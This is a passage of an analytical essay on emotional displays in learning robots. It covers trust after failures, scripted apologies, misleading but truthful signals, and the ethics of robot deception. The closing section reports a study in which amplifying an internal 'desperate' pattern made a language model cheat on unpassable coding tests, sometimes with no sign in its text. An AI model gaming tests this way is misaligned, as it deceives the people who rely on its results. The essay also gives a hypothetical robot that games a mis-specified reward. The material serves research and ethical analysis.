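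People who heard the robot speak stopped earlier than people who saw its faces (t = −2.036, p = 0.046), a difference of about 0.48 standard deviations. The researchers also measured calibration as the gap between each press and the moment when the robot's table of estimates converged. This gap did not differ significantly between the groups.

Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that speech made the learning more transparent than faces did. But pressing earlier is better only if the other group pressed too late, and even then the robots may have learned at different speeds. Suppose the speaking robots converged after three rounds of training and their viewers pressed after four, while the robots with faces converged after four and their viewers pressed after five. Both groups would have pressed one round late and understood the robot equally well. Some difference in learning speed could arise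 by chance, because each robot started from a random arrangement.

People may have had other reasons to stop a talking robot early. They may have taken "I am doing great" as an announcement that it had finished, although the robot said this after a single large prediction error. Or they may have wanted it to be quiet, and pressing the button ended the session. Angelopoulos and colleagues had expected that constant speech might annoy people.

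The p-value is weak evidence too. Three groups make three pairs to compare, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.017. The researchers also compared the groups on 18 attributes, such as "awkward" and "emotional". Comparing every pair on every attribute makes 54 tests. Three of these had p-values below 0.05, and two or three would be expected by chance alone.

Finding no difference in the gap doesn't show that the displays worked equally well, either. With 36 people per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.67 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. An average gap can also hide large errors. If half of a group stops two rounds too early and the other half stops two rounds too late, the average is zero unless the researchers ignore the sign of each person's gap.

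Convergence is also a debatable standard. Participants judged whether the robot had found the best route, but a robot can follow the best route while its estimates are still changing. Someone who pressed as soon as the robot found that route could therefore count as having pressed too early.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report that people pressed "as soon as the robot learned", which would be good calibration. But every group saw a display, and participants may not have needed it to tell when the robot had learned. If stacking order does not matter, two cubes on three pillars have nine arrangements, and the robot can always reach the target in at most two moves. Anyone who sees it do so repeatedly can conclude that it has learned the route. Hilpert and colleagues found that onlookers could broadly follow a robot's performance without any emotional display, and the Furhat's viewers had an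 easier task to follow.

Ratings of safety, comfort and reliability did not differ among the groups either (p > 0.7). People found the robot with the mixed display warmer than the one that only spoke (p = 0.027), but they were no better at judging when it had finished learning.

### Trust in robots that make mistakes

Owners will often decide how much to trust a robot after seeing it fail. Researchers have studied the effects of emotional expression at that moment, but the emotions were scripted.

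*Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment in which people made a pretend omelette with a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order. One was silent and made no mistakes. Another was also silent but dropped an egg, then tried a different way of handing it over. The expressive version also dropped an egg, but it looked sad, apologised and said it would try something different. It also asked people whether they were ready for each egg. The researchers analysed data from 21 people.

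| | Silent, no mistake | Silent, drops an egg | Expressive, drops an egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose it as their kitchen assistant | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |

People trusted the expressive robot significantly more than the silent one that made the same mistake (p = 0.008). The expressive robot's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the robot that made no mistake, although working with the expressive robot took about 50% longer. Three people even misjudged the robots' relative speed, saying that the silent, faultless one seemed slow compared with the others.

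Part of the extra trust may have been justified. A robot that asks whether you are ready and warns you before trying something new is easier to work with, even if it drops just as many eggs. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this information from that of the sad face, because the same version of the robot had both. The apology was misleading in one respect. One participant liked that the robot told him when it realised it had dropped the egg, but the drop and the apology were both programmed.

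The experiment also revealed a problem with asking people about trust. At the end, the expressive robot asked whether it had got the job, and at least nine people struggled to answer. One said yes and then chose the faultless robot in the questionnaire. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. Researchers should therefore keep the robot out of the conversation when they ask about trust.

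Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured how trust changed from one event to the next. Thirty people at a university worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam blocks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks in a store. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed by design, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Before people worked with the robot, their trust averaged 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

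| | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and a glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the first task, trust fell by 19.5 points and recovered 8.6 of them (44%) after the apology. In the second, it recovered 38% of the loss. Naderi and colleagues attribute this recovery to the robot's expressions. They may be right, but every participant saw the expressions, so some of the recovery might have happened without them as annoyance faded. The sad face always came with the apology, so its separate effect is unknown.

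Even if the expressions caused the whole recovery, they probably did not improve calibration. Laplace's rule of succession estimates reliability from a few outcomes by adding one to the number of successes and dividing by the number of attempts plus two. The estimate is 2/3 (67%) after one success and 2/4 (50%) after a success and a failure. An apology is neither a success nor a failure, so the estimate stays at 50%. People could reasonably raise it a little if they took the apology as evidence that the robot could detect its own errors, but in this experiment the apology was not evidence of that.

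Much of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's manner. In the block task, ratings of its warmth and communication rose from the mid-60s to the high 70s after the apology, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. After one failure, 90% of people would have given the robot another task of the same kind, but after two only 63% would, despite two apologies. The first apology lowered trust further among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots. That is a tiny group, but several of them said they would prefer immediate action to an apology on a noisy building site.

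### Measuring reliance with bets and wrong answers

Two recent experiments measured what people did as well as what they said. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that had to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, they bet $2 on the robot or on a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

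The trust score fell by an average of 3.40 points when the arm failed to grip the bottle and by 2.46 when it froze. After two further videos in which the arm succeeded, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least medium confidence. The robot never apologised or showed an emotion. People who had first seen only a failure still trusted the robot slightly less than the others did (3.88 against 4.58), but more than they had before the first video. We can't tell from this how much of the recovery in the construction experiment was due to the apology, because that robot didn't demonstrate any new success. But the result does show that performance alone can restore trust, and trust restored this way is based on some evidence.

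One failure hardly affected the bets. When the arm threw a reusable thermos in the bin and left the bottle on the table, the average score rose by 0.19, and 42% of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the kinds of failure differed in their effect is weak after correction (adjusted p = 0.068). An emotional display might improve calibration in such a case by lowering trust. If a learning robot received an unexpected penalty for throwing away the thermos, it would show distress, and viewers might look again.

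Betting would also suit a test of emotional displays on a learner. Researchers could pause the robot once when it succeeds at 40% of its attempts and again when it succeeds at 90%, and ask viewers to bet $2 on either its next attempt or a lottery that wins 65% of the time. Betting on the robot at 40% or on the lottery when the robot is at 90% would then cost 50 cents on average. A fair coin would be a worse alternative than the lottery because the same mistakes would cost 20 cents and 80 cents, so someone who always trusted the robot would do quite well.

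The other experiment shows how emotional behaviour can make people rely on a robot that performs poorly. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search an outdoor area for cubes with a robotic dog. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed. It also either ignored the student or behaved attentively, following them around, doing a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube, and lowering its head when they didn't. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

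Afterwards the students solved nine visual puzzles, each with four possible answers. Before the students answered each one, the dog walked to the answer it recommended. The researchers had told them that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. It recommended a wrong answer on five of the harder puzzles, and the researchers counted how often the students chose the same wrong answer.

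Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as students who had worked with a competent one. They did so more often than students whose dog had been incompetent and inattentive, though the difference was borderline (p = 0.05). The effect of attentiveness depended on competence (p = 0.035), and attentiveness made no clear difference when the dog had been good at searching. In interviews, 68% of the students with the incompetent, attentive dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the incompetent, inattentive one. One explained that the dog was "like me", because people do not get everything right either.

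The measure detects too much trust but not too little, so a student who ignored the dog would get a perfect score even if its advice had usually been right. The puzzles also differed from the search, so success at finding cubes was a poor reason to follow the dog's answers. Still, the study is the best recent evidence that emotional behaviour can increase reliance on a robot that has performed badly. Manor and colleagues regard this as useful, especially for robots that learn from people, because it preserves trust in the early phase of learning. But a learner makes most of its mistakes early on, and a person who trusts it then may fail to check its work.

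### What carries over to a display of learning

The omelette robot, the construction robot and the dog did not compute their emotions from learning. People would probably react similarly to a robot that did, because an onlooker can't tell a scripted sad face from one driven by prediction error. A learner that looks sad after failing may therefore get sympathy and another chance, whether or not its estimates are improving.

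But the scripted faces gave people no information beyond the failure itself. A computed display could do better by showing strong distress when the robot had expected to succeed and little when it had expected to fail. An owner who noticed the difference could learn something about the robot's expectations. In two experiments reported in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues let people learn either that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance or that they did not. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that such warnings can help people form more appropriate expectations, and that most robots signal uncertainty crudely, for example as a yes or no.

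People can also rely on a robot more sensibly without trusting it more. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied operators who could share control with a robot that sometimes became unreliable. Yanco, one of the researchers, summarises the results in a set of slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*. Feedback about the robot's confidence did not change operators' trust, but it helped them choose better when to take control. It also gave them more work and led them to switch modes more often, so Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

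*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that approachable robots share design conventions for conveying warmth and competence but have none for showing what they can and cannot do. It proposes standard signals for this, like traffic signals, so that people would not have to learn new ones for every robot.

Joy and distress would be a poor choice for such a standard if people read them as signs of competence. Suppose the two robots from the start of this section receive a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each task takes a single step, and each robot's estimate has settled at its true success rate.

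| | 90% robot | 40% robot |
|---|---|---|
| Joy after each success | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Distress after each failure | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With the colour-learning NAO's threshold of 0.2, the good robot would show distress ten times in every hundred attempts and never show joy, while the poor robot would show distress 60 times and joy 40 times. An owner who chose the robot that showed less distress would get the good one, but choosing the robot that showed more joy would mean getting the poor one. Averaging the signed errors would not distinguish the robots, because the average is zero for both.

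A robot could instead show its estimate before each attempt. Once the estimates have settled, at about 0.9 for the good robot and 0.4 for the poor one, they are a direct signal of how far to rely on each robot. If the good robot's estimate starts at 0 and its learning rate is 0.1, the estimate averages only 0.59 after ten attempts, so the owner would trust the robot too little for a while. If the poor robot's estimate starts at 1, it still averages 0.61 after ten attempts at the same learning rate, so the owner would trust the robot too much. A designer should therefore start the estimates low where mistakes are serious.

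## How a truthful signal can still mislead

In the example of the two robots, every smile followed a real prediction error, yet an owner who chose the robot that smiled more would have picked the worse one. Designers still respond to worries about deception by saying that the displays are faithful.

Hilpert and colleagues warn in the ethical statement of their paper on Insight that people may rely too much on simulated emotions and think a robot more sentient or capable than it is. Their remedy is to compute the signal from actual learning updates. They also warn that signals resembling distress or satisfaction could manipulate teachers into giving more feedback. They rely on their criterion of relevance, which requires a signal to serve teaching, to prevent this. They call for studies with more varied participants because people from different cultures and neurodiverse people may interpret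 the "Aha!" metaphor differently.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument that a computed display is honest has four steps:

1. The program computes the display from the prediction error.
2. The display therefore follows the prediction error.
3. People infer from the display only what the prediction error means.
4. The display therefore gives people no false beliefs.

A designer can check the first two steps in the code. Designers usually leave out the third, a claim about people, although the conclusion depends on it. A positive prediction error means only that the last time step turned out better than the program had estimated, measured by the reward it receives. But someone who sees a smile may conclude that the robot is getting better at its job or that it enjoys the work.

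Suppose a robot smiles 100 times, always after a positive error, but only 60 of those errors relate to the owner's task. An owner who takes every smile as a sign of progress on the task will be wrong 40 times. Computing the errors more accurately would not reduce that number.

People can also mislead each other with true statements. *Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) describes an account of deception that includes paltering, or distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. A palterer has an ulterior purpose, but a robot's smile can have the same effect even if nobody intended it.

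### A blank face

Prediction errors are close to zero when a robot has mastered its task, and also when it has not yet found anything to learn from. A cleaning robot that has trained for weeks might estimate the value of its next move at 0.95 and that of the best move after it at 1.0, so δ = 0 + 0.95 × 1.0 − 0.95 = 0. A new robot whose estimates are all zero also has zero error on bare floor, so both robots show a neutral face.

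A threshold for showing emotion makes blank faces more common. The colour-learning NAO of Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens showed joy only when its error exceeded 0.2. If a robot with the same threshold started with every estimate at zero, and its task gave a single reward of 0.2 at the end, its errors could never exceed 0.2, so it would learn the whole task without showing joy.

One remedy is to read the face together with the behaviour, as Hilpert and colleagues recommend for Insight. This works well for the two cleaning robots, because anyone can see which one is cleaning. It works less well when a robot behaves badly with a blank face, because the robot may have settled on a poor route or may not yet have received its first reward. A small light that came on after the robot's first large error would distinguish these cases, at least for a visitor who had not watched from the beginning.

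But the reply also counts against a larger claim in the same paper, that an observer could tell from a robot's affective output alone whether it is "stuck", "consolidating" or "malfunctioning". A robot stuck in a settled bad habit has the same output as a fully trained one.

### Joy about something else

A robot may smile about a curiosity reward, as the household robot in the bedroom did, but people who see it smile at work will probably assume that it is smiling about the work. Suppose the cleaning robot also gets a curiosity bonus of 1.5 the first time it enters any cell. With all its estimates at zero, it enters a new cell and breaks a vase, at a penalty of 1.0. Then δ = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the robot smiles after breaking the vase.

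Because rewards add up, a designer can fix this by having the program keep separate estimates for the task and for curiosity. The program then computes an error for each, here −1.0 for the task and +1.5 for curiosity. The robot could show distress for the task error and lean forward with interest for the curiosity error. The owner in the bedroom story would then have seen interest instead of joy, which is closer to the truth.

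Separate estimates don't help if the task reward is wrong. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 0.5 whenever its sensor changes from "dirty" to "clean", and the robot discovers that it can tip over a plant pot and clean up the soil. It shows joy as it cleans, and the owner sees a happy robot doing its job. After a few repetitions, the joy spreads back to the earlier step of tipping the pot, as it did in the corridor, and the robot begins to smile then too.

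The display exposes the mistake only if the owner knows that joy refers to the programmed reward. An owner who knows this would have good reason to call the manufacturer, but others may just think the robot is playful.

### Fear that changes nothing

Broekens and Chetouani describe fear in nature as both anticipating distress and changing behaviour to avoid it. In a learning program, one can occur without the other. Broekens and Chetouani list five things a designer can do with a simulated emotion: change the reward, add to the state, adjust settings such as the learning rate, influence the choice of action, or only express it. An observer cannot see which of these the designer chose.

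The NAO expressed fear, but the fear did not affect its choice of response. The fear came from simulating the best-rated response to each colour, and the robot still gave that response except when it picked at random. If the probability of a random pick is 0.1 and the teacher names the feared colour, the robot gives the response it feared about 93% of the time (0.9 plus a third of 0.1). This did no harm because the response was only an eye colour, but a robot carrying hot soup could also show fear of an action and still take it.

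One defence of such displays is that a robot can avoid danger without acting on its fear. If it also uses its simulated steps to update its value estimates, a simulated danger lowers the estimate for the risky move, and the robot usually chooses another. Fear then accompanies avoidance without causing it. This defence fails for a robot that looks ahead only to compute its emotions, because the simulated danger doesn't change its value estimates.

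A designer could instead make the robot behave as people expect, for example by having it stop and call its owner when its fear passes a limit. Broekens and Chetouani leave open whether simulated emotions should influence learning at all, and one drawback is that a robot that always retreats from what it fears never finds out that someone has removed the vase.

The owner's emotions can cause a similar problem. An owner who gets angry with a robot may expect it to look guilty. If it doesn't, the owner may think the scolding had no effect and repeat it, although the robot has already changed its estimate.

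### Feelings people assume

People who taught the expressive iCub rated it as more able to feel pleasure and joy than the mechanical version. The robot in the NAO experiment went further by saying "I am looking forward to this" and "This is a bit scary for me".

A faithful display doesn't correct the belief that the robot has feelings, because that belief isn't about the size of δ. It could even strengthen the belief, since an owner who hears that the smile comes from the robot's real learning, and not from a script, may find it easier to believe that the smile is sincere. Nobody appears to have tested this. The theory's language is also awkward here, because it describes emotions as manifestations of prediction errors. Broekens and Chetouani put "felt" in quotation marks when they write about the robot's emotions, but an owner who sees only the robot's face doesn't get that qualification.

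Still, teachers who gave the iCub a high rating for joy in a questionnaire may not have firmly believed that it felt joy. Some may have been describing the character it seemed to play, as people do with a puppet. Designers can also avoid much of the problem in speech by using literal wording. "Red may turn out worse than I predict" gives the same information as the remark about being scared, but more precisely.

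### Distress and kinder ratings

Showing distress might also change the feedback a robot learns from. Suppose a teacher would normally give −1 whenever the robot breaks a vase, but feels sorry for it and softens each rating by half the distress it showed last time. The robot's learning rate α is 0.1, and no later rewards count.

| Broken vase | Teacher's rating | δ | Estimate afterwards | Estimate if every rating were −1 |
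|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −0.80 | −0.66 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| 4 | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| 5 | −0.77 | −0.52 | −0.30 | −0.41 |

The teacher's pity slows the learning, but only temporarily. The robot shows less distress as it comes to expect the penalty, so the teacher pities it less and returns to ratings of −1. Displaying prediction errors is better in this respect than displaying sadness after every low rating, which would keep provoking the teacher's pity.

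The harm lasts only if the teacher keeps being lenient. If the teacher settles on −0.4 for a broken vase but still gives −0.5 for a missed patch of dirt, the robot will eventually prefer breaking a vase to missing a patch of dirt.

This is an argument, not a finding. In the NAO experiment, 41 people taught a robot that showed emotions, and none gave an answer that differed from the correct reward. That is only slightly reassuring, because the robot asked whether a colour was right, which left its teachers little room to be kind. Sophie's teachers had more room to be kind, and about 70% of their rewards were positive even though she could not show them a sad face.

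The relevance criterion of Hilpert and colleagues offers little protection because it covers only which signals a designer builds, not how a teacher reacts to them. Displays of insight should cause less of this pressure than displays of distress, since insight has no negative side. Designers can also have the robot ask teachers for facts instead of scores, as the NAO did.

### Whether such a display deceives

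The designers say that the emotions are simulated, as Hilpert and colleagues do for Insight. They are honest about this in their paper, but most owners will see the robot without reading the paper.

British guidance addressed emotional robots before most of this research was done. In 2010, a group convened by two research councils, the EPSRC and the AHRC, drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them with commentary. The fourth rule has two versions. The semi-legal version forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and adds that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The version for the general public only forbids using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit such users.

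The drafters found this rule the hardest to phrase. They allow a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who owns or meets it can find out what it really is, perhaps through a bar code or a register.

Transparency in this rule means that people can tell they are dealing with a machine, whereas Broekens and Chetouani use the word to mean that people can follow the machine's learning. A display could improve one kind of transparency and damage the other. For instance, a child might learn from a robot's sad face that the robot had made a mistake, but also come to believe that it was unhappy. A learning robot could come with a page that explains which reward its joy refers to and whether its fear affects what it does. That would help with several of the problems above, though only for owners who read it.

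Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, set a stricter standard. They argue that deception doesn't require intent and that we should look at the person who ends up with the false belief. Their example is baby dolls in dementia care. The makers designed the dolls as toys, but some patients believe they are real babies and give up their own beds for them. In the same way, a person who believes that a robot has emotions is deceived, whatever the designer meant and even if the robot's smile is computed from δ.

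They do not think all deception is wrong. Audiences can enjoy a show robot while knowing it is a trick, and a robotic seal can comfort people in care. They think deception is wrong when it harms people or society, and they distinguish two kinds of harm. People may become attached to a robot that cannot care for them, or they may overestimate its abilities and leave it decisions it cannot make. Developers and sellers share the responsibility if they should have foreseen the harm.

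Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that constant reminders that a robot is only a machine would prevent attachment. They would rather make manufacturers prove that a product is safe, as drug companies must, and prohibit sensitive uses such as the care of young children until there is convincing evidence of a benefit.

Tom Sorell, who helped draft the British rules, and Heather Draper disagree. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, they hold that deception requires intentionally creating a false belief, and that it is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate people for selfish ends. By that standard, a designer who sincerely wants to help teachers deceives nobody.

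The broader definition has a weakness: it counts every misunderstanding of a robot as deception, even an owner mistaking a blank face for boredom. The other half of the Sharkeys' argument, about harm that a designer should have foreseen, is what matters in practice. Broekens and Chetouani predicted in print that people would expect a fearful robot to act on its fear, so a manufacturer could hardly claim ignorance if someone relied on that and got hurt.

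Danaher defends simulated emotions on different grounds. He distinguishes deception about the outside world from two kinds of deception about the robot itself. In superficial state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

Danaher argues that superficial deception is usually not deception at all. We cannot observe another mind directly, so we judge even a partner's love by behaviour. He thinks we should apply the same standard to robots, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. This is a claim about evidence and leaves open what emotions are. If a robot behaves completely and consistently as though it cared about someone, that person is justified in treating the care as genuine. Painted eyes do not meet this condition, because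 nothing else the robot does suggests that it can see.

This condition narrows the defence. A robot that looks afraid and then does what it seemed to fear is inconsistent, so Danaher's own test counts against it. The emotional behaviour of most learning robots is also far from complete. A cleaning robot that smiles after positive errors, for example, does not seek comfort or cheer anyone up. Danaher would call its joy incomplete rather than false, but that does little to help an owner decide whether scolding the robot is cruel. When a robot's inner workings are a known table of 1,024 numbers, it is hard to see why its face should be better evidence than the table.

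Danaher's view would also make the problem of kinder ratings worse. He argues that when we are unsure whom we owe duties to, we should err on the side of including too many. If a robot's distress were convincing enough to pass his test, its teacher would have a moral reason to soften the ratings, even if this harmed the robot's learning.

Danaher is much more critical of hidden state deception, which he regards as a form of betrayal. A learning robot could commit it even with a perfectly faithful display. Suppose a manufacturer sets the threshold for joy at 0.2 and the threshold for distress at −2, in a task where no error ever falls below −1. Every smile then corresponds to a real positive error, but the robot never shows distress, even when its errors are negative. A designer who claims a robot is honest because its display is faithful should at least publish the thresholds.

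### A contrast with language models

A robot's designer writes the rule that connects its face to its learning, but nobody writes such a rule for a language model's emotional words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, and strengthened or weakened some of them. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the "desperate" pattern was suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was amplified. In one example, the amplified pattern led the model to cheat although its text showed no sign of desperation. Weakening the "calm" pattern also increased cheating, but left traces in the text, such as outbursts in capital letters. The experiment did not compare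 what the model says about its own emotions with its internal states, so it is only an indirect test of whether the words can be trusted. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they warn that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to conceal them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that such patterns may only reflect how people write about emotions, and that evidence of an emotion belonging to the system would have to follow the system's own history. A robot's prediction errors do follow its own history, so its display meets a condition that the language model's words have not yet been shown to meet. The display can still mislead the robot's owner in all the ways described above.
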